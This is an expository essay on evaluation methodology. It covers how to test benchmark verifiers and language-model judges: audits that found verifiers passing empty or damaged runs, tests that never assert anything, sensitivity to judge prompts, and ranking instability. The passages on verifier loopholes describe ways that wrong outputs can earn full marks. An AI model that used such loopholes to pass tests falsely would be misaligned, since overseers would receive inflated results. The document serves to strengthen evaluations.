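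Some parts of a check may remain untested even if every known-bad response fails. Suppose an agent must cancel a customer's booking, refund $120 and tell the customer the amount, without changing any other booking. The check has one part for each of these four requirements, and a run passes only if it satisfies all four.

| Known-bad run | Booking cancelled | $120 refunded | Amount stated | Other bookings unchanged |
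|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The agent claims success but changes nothing | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correct except for the cancellation | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct except for the refund | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Correct except for stating the amount | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

All five runs fail, as they should. The builder then deletes one part of the check at a time and runs the set again. Without the refund part, the fourth run passes, so the set tests that part. It tests the cancellation and stated-amount parts in the same way. But without the last part, all five runs still fail. That part could contain a bug that makes it always pass, and this set would not reveal it. The builder needs to add a run that does everything right except that it also cancels someone else's booking.

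The first two runs can't reveal the deletion of any single part, because at least two parts reject each of them. They are still worth including because they are easy to make, and a check that passes them is badly broken. If no response can reveal that a part has been deleted, that part either duplicates another or can never reject a response.

This step tests the set of responses as much as it tests the check. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and on every task at least one candidate revealed that a test had been deleted.

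### What audits of published verifiers found

Zhang and colleagues also audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks. The table covers the five that use a program rather than a judge, and includes only defects that the researchers confirmed by running the verifier.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer-service agents) | 146 | 33 tasks pass a run with one step missing or one value changed; on 24 others, a run that does nothing passes the database comparison |
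| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference solution with one part missing |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 tasks pass a wrong solution or fail a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 33 | 6 tasks pass a damaged output |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 39 | 3 tasks pass a damaged output |

The checks on the 33 τ²-bench tasks caught on average 53% of the runs with a missing step or changed value. The 47% that passed is not an estimate of the false-pass rate α, because real agents don't make these mistakes in the same proportions. On the 24 tasks where a run that does nothing passes the comparison, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, for instance because the agent has to refuse a request. In 23 of them the score depends only on this comparison, so an agent that never replies to the customer gets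 full marks.

The DeepSWE result is the most surprising, because experts wrote its verifiers by hand and Zhang and colleagues considered them the strongest they examined. Zhang and colleagues removed one continuous block of changes at a time from the reference solution and scored what was left. When they removed single lines instead, the incomplete solutions still got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation, so they reported only the result for blocks. They count any solution with a missing block as incomplete, but a block can also contain only documentation or tidying, so some of the 36 cases could be harmless.

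For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read the verifiers' code and reported 723 suspected defects, of which 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36, affecting 27 tasks. Another 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks, so 27 is probably an undercount. In one confirmed pattern, the verifier compares totals but not individual records, so a data-processing solution gets full marks even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another verifier searches a statistical script for certain phrases without running it, so it passes a solution that replaces patients' survival times with random numbers.

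Of the 158 suspected defects, 91 made a verifier too lenient and 29 made one too strict. The Apache reports had the opposite balance, with 428 false alarms and 15 wrong passes. The software was different, and the faults were also found in different ways. Apache developers reported problems they had run into, while the models searched the code for errors in both directions. The models also tended to exaggerate how serious a defect was, so the exact ratio of lenient to strict defects is uncertain.

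Testing a check with simple known-bad responses can miss serious gaps in it. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Zhang and colleagues kept, the official tests rejected every empty solution and every reference solution with a line removed. Yet the automated attack that Gupta and Joshi cite found wrong solutions that passed on 28.5% of the tasks it sampled. Passing this procedure is a minimum requirement for a check and does not prove it sound.

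### Passes that check nothing

Some tests pass because they never compare anything. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found an extreme case while repeating an earlier study of code review. In the tests released with that study for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, each test defined a function containing three assertions but never called it, so any program that loaded without an error passed. The fault is in that study's version of the tests, not necessarily in the original benchmark.

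The released tests passed all 533 programs labelled correct and 252 of the 533 labelled buggy. They rejected only programs that failed to load, though from these totals alone they would seem lenient but useful. Once Farrag called the assertions, all the buggy programs failed, as did 26 of those labelled correct.

The missing call also affected later results. The original study had a filter that used the tests to decide whether to overrule a model's rejection of a program. In Farrag's repetition, the filter wrongly cleared buggy MBPP programs 8 times with the released tests and never when the assertions ran.

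Vahabzadeh and colleagues describe several quieter ways for this to happen:

- A loop tests the wrong variable in its stopping condition and never reaches the assertion inside it.
- A query returns no results because the test looks in a place where its data is not visible, so there is nothing to compare.
- A test expects the program to raise an error, but has no instruction to fail if the error never comes.
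- The software that runs the tests skips some of them because their names don't follow its naming rule.

General-purpose tools are unlikely to catch the faults that cause false passes. Vahabzadeh and colleagues ran FindBugs, which scans Java code for common errors, on 50 faulty tests of all kinds, and it detected none of the faults.

A check can also pass because its condition never applies. One assertion in Kaufman and Murali tests a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The assertion holds if the function returns "false" or if the list contains such a pair, so a function that always returned "false" would pass on every list. Similarly, if a check requires every bullet point to have at most 15 words, a response without bullets will usually pass, because most programming languages treat a statement about every item in an empty list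 as true.

Counting the comparisons a check makes exposes most of these cases. The MBPP tests contain three assertions each, so 533 correct programs should have produced 1,599 executed assertions, but the count would have been zero. For conditional rules, the count should include how often the condition applied, since an assertion can run without testing the part that matters. The builder can set a minimum count for each constraint and investigate any response that falls below it. If a bug made the check skip its comparisons, the result is no verdict. If the response has no bullets, the constraint's written entry should specify whether bullets were required.

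A count won't reveal a comparison that runs but cannot fail. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran sixteen deliberately broken programs through hidden tests for four small programming tasks. The tests caught fifteen. The sixteenth program sorted the list it received in place, which changes the caller's data. The test meant to catch this used a list that was already sorted, so sorting it changed nothing.

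Gozel calls a hidden test *reachable* if some known-bad program fails it while passing all the visible tests. Twelve of the suite's thirteen tests were reachable, all but the one with the sorted list. A test that everything passes also inflates partial scores. When Gozel removed the sorted-list test, the average share of hidden tests passed on that task fell from 68% to 52% in one run and from 67% to 51% in another.

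### When a stricter check asks for too much

Adding a test for whatever slipped through is the obvious way to fix a false pass, but it can turn the false pass into a false fail if the new test checks for something the task doesn't require. In the case of Gozel's sorted-list test, the specification doesn't require the program to leave its input unchanged, so the sixteenth program arguably did nothing wrong. If Gozel had simply replaced the list with an unsorted one, the test would have begun to reject programs for breaking an unwritten rule.

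Gozel found this by tracing each hidden test to a sentence in the specification. One other test, which required a particular kind of error when the input was not text, had no such sentence. Nobody noticed either problem until after the main experiment, although the aim from the start had been to catch unjustified tests. Neither changed the experiment's main counts.

Zhang and colleagues have evidence that adding tests freely can make verifiers much less accurate. Veritas gives its coding agents nine rules for writing verifiers, including one to make each comparison as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Without these rules, the agents wrote more assertions for τ²-bench, and their verifiers rejected more correct runs. Agreement with the official verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.79 to 0.25. Even with the rules, the verifiers passed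 only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

In one airline task, a verifier failed a correct booking because it included a free bag. The airline's policy gives that customer a free bag, but the agent that wrote the verifier had not seen the policy. The specification that a builder traces tests to must therefore include every applicable policy as well as the prompt.

For each part of a check, the builder can record the sentence in the task that justifies it and a known-bad response that only this part catches. In the booking example, the last part comes from the instruction not to change other bookings, and its known-bad response is the run that cancels someone else's booking. If no sentence justifies a part, the builder should remove it, or add the requirement to the task and collect new responses. Each part also needs a known-bad response before anyone relies on it. After every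 addition to the check, the builder should rerun it on the correct responses and their harmless rewrites to catch any new false fails.

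## Setting and testing the strictness of a language-model judge

A word counter's strictness is set by a number in its code, but a language-model judge's strictness depends on the wording of its prompt, the model behind it and the program that reads its reply. A small change to any of these three can alter the pass rate, even if nobody meant to change the standard.

### Where the strictness comes from

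The most obvious source of strictness is the threshold in the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gives a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy for AI agents. The strict version makes it unsafe to share user data with any third party "unless the user has explicitly authorized that exact recipient". The lenient version makes it unsafe only if the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the sharing causes significant harm. An agent that gives a customer's phone number to a courier the customer never mentioned would fail under the strict version and probably pass under the lenient one.

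The strict version also tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, while the lenient one tells it to lean towards "safe". The effect of these defaults is hard to predict from the policy alone, because it depends on how often the judge treats a case as doubtful.

The rest of the prompt matters too, including any role it gives the judge ("You are a harsh grader") and how detailed it is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran 60 judge designs on 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. More detailed prompts hardly changed that, but they reduced the share of errors that were false passes by 28.9 percentage points. With errors on 3.5% of the answers, such a shift would lower the observed pass rate by about 2 points. The labels for most answers came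 from agreement among the judges themselves, so the judges' real accuracy may be lower.

The program that reads the verdict can also change how strict the judge is. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges that Weng and colleagues tested, returned malformed JSON at least once on 55 of 300 cases. A pipeline should record an unreadable reply as no verdict, because recording it as a fail makes the judge stricter and recording it as a pass makes it more lenient.

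### Rewording a policy and changing its threshold

Weng and colleagues tested whether judges respond only to changes in what a policy means. They gave four small, cheap models logs of AI agents at work, along with a policy that lists six grounds for calling a log unsafe. The logs came from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. They then changed the policy but not the logs.

Three kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning:

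- *Sentence structure:* "The agent must not share private information" becomes "Private information must not be shared by the agent".
- *Vocabulary:* "must not" becomes "is prohibited from".
- *Position of exceptions:* an exception moves from the middle of a rule to the front.

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the force of the rule, the conduct it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the verdict in uncertain cases, and the level of risk that makes an action unsafe. The annotators approved 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the team replaced the rest. Even unanimous approval leaves room for doubt, because one of the study's examples replaces "authorization" with "consent", and a court order can authorise a disclosure without anyone's consent.

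A judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays exactly the same. The study therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured the *excess flip rate*:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on an identical rerun

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look like the least stable of the four judges, because each kind of equivalent rewrite changed roughly 7% to 9% of its verdicts. But 6.8% also changed between identical runs, so its average excess was only 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. The table adds GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model tested for comparison.

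| Judge | Verdicts that change on an identical rerun | Average excess, equivalent rewrites | Largest excess, one kind of rewrite | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

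Weng and colleagues report that rewording the policy had its largest effect, 9.1%, on DeepSeek V3.2 when exceptions were moved to the front, but their results also include a 10.4% effect on Gemini 3 Flash from changes to sentence structure. In one log, an agent republished an article from a public health website. The human labellers rated this safe, and so did DeepSeek V3.2 in all three runs under the original policy. When "must not" was changed to "is prohibited from", DeepSeek V3.2 rated the same log unsafe and cited the website's copyright notice.

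Ambiguous cases do not explain the effect. For the three judges whose replies were always readable, the average excess was 2.7% to 3.7% on clear logs and 3.3% to 4.0% on ambiguous ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found more instability on borderline questions when it compared two equivalent prompts, but used only ten questions.

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one had a much larger effect than rewording did, flipping between 32% and 71% of the four small judges' verdicts. Of the 398 flips, 397 went from unsafe to safe. Each judge's response to the lenient policy was more than four times its average response to rewording, so the figures don't support the study's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

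The conclusion fits better when only a verb changes. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" produced excess rates between −2.5% and 6.1%, about the same as for the equivalent rewrites. The strict and lenient policies differ in their verbs, thresholds and defaults, so the study can't show which of these changed the verdicts, but the verb alone probably did little.

A judge that changes many verdicts when the threshold changes may also be changing the wrong ones. ASSEBench gives each log two human labels, one strict and one lenient. Weng and colleagues call a log clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. A clear log should keep its verdict when the threshold changes, yet the four judges flipped between 30% and 68% of the clear logs. The study's strict policy may be stricter than the one the human labellers used. If it isn't, many of these verdicts were wrong under one policy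 or the other. The study scored only the direction of the flips, so a judge that flipped the wrong logs could still do well on this part if the flips went in the right direction.

### The composite score and the Judge Card

The study combines its results in a *Policy Invariance Score*, with any negative total set to zero:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U]

- E is the average excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative rates counted as zero.
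- D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction.
- U is the share of a judge's flips that the study calls unreasonable, because they occur on clear logs under equivalent rewrites.

For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 1.1%, D is 99.2% and U is 18%, which gives a score of 0.70. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.47 and DeepSeek V3.2, whose U is 43%, scores 0.28. Gemini 3 Flash scores between 0.03 and 0.41, because 153 of its comparisons had an unreadable reply. Leaving out those comparisons gives an excess of 7.6%, and counting each as a flip gives 26.6%.

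The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect the team's view of how much each failure matters and are not based on data about the consequences of those failures. The team also chose the multiplier of 5, which puts the worst result close to zero. With a multiplier of 1, the highest and lowest scores would be 0.94 and about 0.8, so the study's claim that judges differ by "more than a factor of 20" depends on the multiplier.

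U accounts for most of the points judges lose and is the hardest part to interpret, because it includes ordinary run-to-run variation. The test used five kinds of rewrite, three of them equivalent. If a judge's flips were completely random, U would be about 40% when two-thirds of its logs were clear and about 30% when half were. GPT-5.4-mini had the sample with half the logs clear, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the sample with two-thirds clear, so the difference in samples may explain part of GPT-5.4-mini's lead. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nearly half its score because its U was 31%, even though rewording caused no excess flips.

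The scores also vary with the policy and the test date. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's average excess went from the smallest of the four small judges to the largest, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0.28 to 0.66. In a later repeat of the original test, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.48, possibly because its provider had updated the model.

Weng and colleagues therefore propose publishing a *Judge Card* with every evaluation. The card gives the three components next to the score, so that readers can apply their own weights. It also records the judge's version, the date, the policy, the number of reruns, the output format, the rule for reading replies and the number of unreadable replies. The separate components are more useful than the score to someone building an evaluation, but only a test on the policy in use will give the right values for them.

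### What "strict" does in a prompt

A common way to make a judge stricter is to tell it to be strict. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested this on a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken, marked out of 35. Two people had marked every student's work, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. With a neutral prompt, the marks given by 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) differed from the human average by between 2.85 and 7.49 points.

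The team then began the prompt by telling the model, in three sentences, that it was a harsh teaching assistant, that it should award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and that it should never give partial credit if the task did not run correctly. The average error rose to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 models, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

The ban on partial credit was enough by itself to make Mistral Small give everyone zero. It contradicted the rubric, which awarded marks for each part of a task. The word "harsh" had much less effect. The model's error was 3.66 points with the neutral prompt and 4.23 when only an adjective changed to "harsh". With the other two sentences in place, the error was about 25 points even when the prompt called the marker "fair".

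The strict prompt affected leading commercial models less, raising GPT-5.5's error from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, it made 7 of the 17 open-weight models more accurate, because they had been marking too generously. The effect of a lenient prompt was just as unpredictable. It cut GPT-5.4's error from 4.69 to 2.69 points on the first exam but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second, which was worth about 65 points. A word that corrects a judge's bias on one set of responses can therefore increase its error on another.

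Assigning a judge a lenient or strict role also affects pass-or-fail verdicts unevenly across models. In *SLMJury* (2026), a lenient role lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points because the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 12 points because the model rejected correct solutions. The best judges in the study barely changed.

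Telling a judge to fail doubtful cases can also make it fail compliant outputs. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used GPT-5 Pro to check whether 200 model outputs followed their formatting instructions, and told it to fail any output it was uncertain about. It failed 37. The researchers then read ten of the fails and ten of the passes, and found that all 20 outputs clearly complied, so all ten of those fails were wrong.

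A sample of ten is small, and the result is compatible with as few as 70% of the 37 fails being wrong. If all the passes were right, the false-fail rate β would still be about 14% in that case, and 18.5% if all 37 fails were wrong. None of the ten was borderline, so the judge failed outputs that a person had no doubt were compliant. The researchers did not run the judge without the instruction, so it is unclear how many of these errors the instruction caused. Their sample also contained no violations, so it can't be used to estimate how many the judge would pass.

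### Writing the policy and testing it from both sides

Adjectives and defaults leave the judge to decide where the line is. A decision rule puts the line in the policy. Suppose a customer-service agent has to protect customers' data. Instead of "be strict about privacy", the judge's prompt could contain these instructions:

- *Fail* if the agent gives a customer's contact details or order history to anyone else, unless the customer named that recipient in the conversation.
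- *No verdict* if the log does not show who received the information.
- *Pass* otherwise.
- *Borderline example, pass:* the customer writes "my sister will collect it", and the agent tells the sister when the order will be ready.
- *Borderline example, fail:* the customer agrees to give a courier an address, and the agent also gives the courier the customer's order history.

The "no verdict" line separates missing evidence from borderline conduct, whereas "when in doubt, fail" treats them alike. The examples settle the cases that people are most likely to argue about. The builder should also check the instructions for contradictions, like the one between the exam rubric and the ban on partial credit. A verdict that doesn't match its explanation is one sign of a contradiction. In the exam study, both human markers gave an answer full marks, but a model listed 10 points of credit in its explanation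 and then entered a score of 0.

To test the judge, the builder needs logs that people have labelled. At least two people should apply the policy to each log without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. If they disagree, the log is ambiguous, and the judge's verdict on it can reasonably vary somewhat. The same people should then label the logs again under a more lenient version of the policy, to establish which verdicts should change.

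ASSEBench's two labels don't distinguish doubt about a log from a difference between the strict and lenient policies. A log can clearly break the strict policy and meet the lenient one, yet Weng and colleagues would call it ambiguous. *FlexGuard* (2026), a study of content moderation, treats the correct label as dependent on how strictly a service enforces its rules, and tests moderation models under strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

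With both sets of labels, the right results are as follows.

| Kind of log | Policy reworded, same meaning | Policy made more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Violates both versions | Still fails | Still fails |
| Violates only the strict version | Still fails | **Changes to a pass** |
| Complies with both versions | Still passes | Still passes |
| People disagree under the same version | May vary | May vary |

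A judge that ignored the policy would score perfectly on the first column. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a version of this problem in image-moderation models, which often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the new policy when the policy changed.

The builder should run the original prompt at least three times to measure ordinary variation, then run each equivalent rewrite. Weng and colleagues calculate that if about 5% of verdicts change between identical runs, it takes about 185 logs to detect a rewrite that changes 5 percentage points more, and 477 to detect one that changes 3 points more. Taking the median of five runs, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec evaluation, reduces ordinary variation but does not remove an effect of wording.

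Text unrelated to the policy should stay out of the prompt. When the team added version numbers and review notes, the four small judges changed 35 verdicts from safe to unsafe and only 8 from unsafe to safe.

### Rules and judges as measuring instruments

Many constraints can be checked by either a rule or a judge, and the case for a judge is strongest when compliant responses can take many forms. A rule that checks for "3 hours" may fail "180 minutes", which a judge will usually accept. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, which seldom pass a wrong answer but fail some correct ones. On a difficult dataset, they passed only 78% of correct answers, and on general science questions, one of them passed just 47%. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems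 whose answers are more difficult to match, so a fixed rule can understate progress.

Rules can also be too strict when they judge agents that use websites. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), the benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule failed a run because the answer was not exactly "Acadia National Park".

The advantages of a rule are that it returns the same verdict every time, anyone can read its tolerance, and its errors follow a pattern. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a set of eight rules for agents' logs that caught every fault of four types and none of two others. A builder who knows this can easily locate the gap, but closing it may fail runs that should pass. An extra rule that required certain steps in order caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, and it failed no clean runs. But it failed 27 of 47 other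 agent runs that the original rules had passed, some of which may simply have taken a different route.

A rule's design usually determines whether it errs towards strictness or leniency. A rule that checks for one accepted form tends to fail compliant responses in other forms, while a rule that checks for listed faults passes any fault not on its list. The direction of a judge's errors can't be predicted from its design in the same way. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed feedback on 366 incorrect student programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false-pass rate α was above 75%.

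Conventional language models that judge web agents appear to have gone from too lenient to too strict within about a year and a half. *AgentRewardBench* found no judge whose passes were right more than 70% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on the same benchmark. Among the conventional language models, 77% to 89% of passes were right, but the models recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Kev-4B, a specialised decision model in the same test, was more lenient. It recognised 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of its passes were right. A builder who had adjusted for a lenient judge in 2025 could therefore have been making a strict judge stricter by late 2026, depending on the judge.

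Some of the newer language models' false fails may have occurred because the models saw only a shortened text version of each page, without screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists similar causes of false fails on phones. For example, a judge may rely too heavily on the last screenshot, or the agent may have changed a setting that no screenshot shows. Rewording the policy cannot fix these errors. The paper also lists criteria stricter than the benchmark's own definition of success, a problem that a clearer decision rule could address.

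A builder can also combine a rule with a judge. Huang and colleagues run the rule first and send only the responses it fails to a judge. This makes the check more lenient than the rule alone, but the judge can add false passes only among those responses. The combination recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone, and more than 98% of its passes were right. If false passes do more harm than false fails, the builder can instead require a pass from both. For OpenAI's haiku prompt, a response would have to satisfy both a line counter and a judge.

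## Checking whether a conclusion survives a change of strictness

Even a well-tested check usually has more than one defensible setting. A word limit could have a tolerance of 0% or 2%, and a judge could use either of two sound prompts. An evaluator who has kept the responses can score them again under each setting with little extra work and see which conclusions depend on the choice.

Three kinds of conclusion respond differently to such a change:

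- A *level* is a figure for one model, such as "complies 90% of the time".
- An *ordering* ranks models by how often they comply.
- A *change* is the effect of an intervention, such as new training or a new system prompt.

The formula for the observed pass rate, q = α + (1 − α − β)π, shows why. Suppose the check has the same false-pass rate α and false-fail rate β for every model, and the two add up to less than 100%. The errors will usually move each model's level, but the model that complies more often still scores higher. The difference between two scores is

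q₁ − q₂ = (1 − α − β)(π₁ − π₂)

so a gap keeps its direction and shrinks. With α at 5% and β at 15%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. The same applies to one model before and after an intervention, as long as the intervention leaves the error rates alone.

### Errors that come from one model's style

The ranking of the models is no longer reliable when the check's error rates differ between them, as in the earlier example of a model that often used bold type. In a simpler version, the check has no false passes, and model A uses much more of the formatting that causes false fails than model B.

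| | True compliance rate | False-fail rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% |
| Model B | 75% | 2% | 0.75 × 0.98 = 73.5% |

Model B leads by 5.5 points although it complies less often. Model A loses its lead once its false-fail rate passes about 8%.

The same numbers could come from one model before and after training. If training removed the formatting but also reduced compliance with the constraint by 5 points, the evaluation would show a gain of 5.5 points. Interventions often change style, so before-and-after comparisons need the same scrutiny as comparisons between models.

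An evaluator can put a limit on this effect. If two models comply equally often, their scores differ by

(1 − π)(α₁ − α₂) + π(β₂ − β₁)

This is a weighted average of the two differences in error rates, so it can't exceed the larger one. The limit also holds if the lower-scoring model really complies more often. A lead that exceeds any plausible difference in α or β therefore can't come from the check alone. In the example, the false-fail rates differ by 13 points and the lead is 5.5, so the lead doesn't show which model complies more often.

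Large effects easily survive a change of strictness. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, studied AI agents that answer questions about a payments database. Filling in the documentation the agents could look up raised accuracy on hard questions by 26 to 36 points on all four models. Giving them the look-up tools with the documentation left blank added at most 5 points on two of the models. The scorer's error rates would have to differ by at least 26 points between set-ups to produce the gain from documentation, but a difference of a few points could explain the gain from the tools alone.

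### Twelve judge prompts and six models

In safety evaluations, changing the judge prompt can shift scores a lot while leaving the ranking of models mostly the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and scored them with 12 judge prompts. The judge was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every prompt used the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge an expert role, and in whether they had it assess each claim separately or the response as a whole.

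DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, but it was the least safe of the six models under all 12 prompts. To compare whole rankings, Zhang used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.89, which means the rankings from two prompts typically differed on the order of at most one of the 15 model pairs.

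The disagreements involved models with similar scores. GLM-5 had more harmful responses than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all six prompts that assessed claims separately. Of the six prompts that asked for one overall verdict, three gave it more harmful responses, two gave it fewer and one gave both models the same number. Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, but the evidence supports this only for DeepSeek V3. The order of the two safest models, MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, differed between prompts in about half of the random resamples of the requests.

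The levels also moved by different amounts. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Copyright requests, a quarter of the set, swung by 39.6 points, while no other category swung by more than 5.4. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt gives the most accurate level.

Rankings of texts can be similarly stable. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), reversing a rubric's scale or reducing it to three levels moved one model's average score on 1,500 texts by 2 to 3 points but barely changed the texts' ranking.

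### Twelve models on Indian financial regulation

In another study, the order changed almost completely. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave 12 models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, along with the passages needed to answer them. The study measures correct answers, but the problem is the same as for compliance. Pall scored the same answers under three rules:

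- *String matching* accepts an answer if its text closely matches the reference answer or it contains the same numbers. On 62 yes-or-no questions, it compares the first word.
- *Judge alone* replaces string matching on the other 344 questions with the verdict of phi4-mini, a small language model unrelated to the 12.
- *Either* accepts an answer if string matching or the judge accepts it, so it is more lenient than both.

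The table gives each model's accuracy, with its rank in brackets. Tied models share a rank, and the next score takes the next number.

| Model | String matching | Judge alone | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1) | 89.7% (9) | 96.6% (5) |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% (2) | 92.4% (7) | 97.3% (4) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3) | 88.7% (10) | 98.0% (1) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.3% (4) | 94.3% (2) | 97.5% (3) |
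| Kimi K2 | 81.5% (5) | 93.4% (5) | 97.8% (2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6) | 87.2% (11) | 94.1% (8) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 78.1% (7) | 93.6% (4) | 96.3% (6) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.1% (8) | 93.8% (3) | 97.5% (3) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.9% (9) | 93.1% (6) | 97.5% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10) | 94.8% (1) | 96.6% (5) |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% (11) | 91.4% (8) | 95.6% (7) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12) | 92.4% (7) | 98.0% (1) |

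The rank correlation between the model rankings from string matching and from the judge was −0.27, where −1 means opposite orders and 1 means identical ones. With only 12 models, this is not significant (p = 0.39), and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.4. Close agreement between the two rankings is therefore unlikely, but the data don't show that they are opposed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same score under both rules but fell from 1st to 9th because most of the other models' scores rose above it. An evaluator who checked only whether its score was stable would have missed the change in rank.

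DeepSeek-R1-Distill moved furthest in the ranking, from last under string matching to joint first under the combined rule. It failed 99 of the 344 judged questions under string matching, and the judge accepted 93 of those answers. The combined rule can't lower any model's score, but it can raise some scores more than others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 23 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7. The combined rule also narrowed the gap between the top and bottom scores from 14.5 points to 3.9, leaving first and second place one answer apart.

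DeepSeek-R1-Distill's rankings before and after its move are both less certain than they look. Pall reviewed 14 of its failed answers on which phi4-mini and a second judge had disagreed. phi4-mini had accepted 10, and Pall thought 7 of those were wrong. These were disputed cases, so the same proportion may not apply to all 93. But losing those seven alone would drop the model from joint first to behind eight others, if the others' scores stayed the same.

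DeepSeek-R1-Distill also did not stay in last place in a second run. The original runs limited output to between 200 and 2,048 tokens, depending on the model, and stored only the first few hundred characters of each answer. Pall reran 11 of the models with a limit of 512 tokens and kept the full text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's string-matching score rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, which put it second, one question behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. No other model's score moved by more than 4.2 points. Pall could not find the cause, though a change in how the provider ran the model may have contributed. The model's jump from last to first therefore depended on the original set of answers as well as on the scoring rule.

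Pall found that the length of a failed answer did not predict whether the judge would accept it, once the analysis allowed for the type of question and the model. Length could have explained the disagreement between the rules, since extra text makes a match harder and a judge can ignore it. A sample of the failed answers that the judge accepted included "50%" where the reference had "fifty per cent", and calculations written out before the result. The calculations were partly due to conflicting instructions, because the general prompt asked for only the answer while the numerical questions asked for the steps.

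Small changes to the judge's rubric also changed the models' ranks. The original rubric allowed numbers to differ from the reference by 1%, and Pall repeated the scoring with a 0.1% tolerance and with no rounding allowed. The correlation with string matching stayed between −0.13 and −0.32, but seven of the 12 models moved by four or more ranks. LLaMA-3.3-70B ranked 3rd when the rubric required exact numbers and 10th when it allowed a 1% difference.

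Eleven of the 12 models scored lower with the 1% allowance than without it, although a judge that applied the rubric consistently would have passed at least as many answers with it. The looser wording must have changed verdicts unrelated to rounding. An answer can therefore pass a stricter version of the rubric and fail a looser one, so the changes in rank across the three versions reflect the judge's instability as well as the tolerance.

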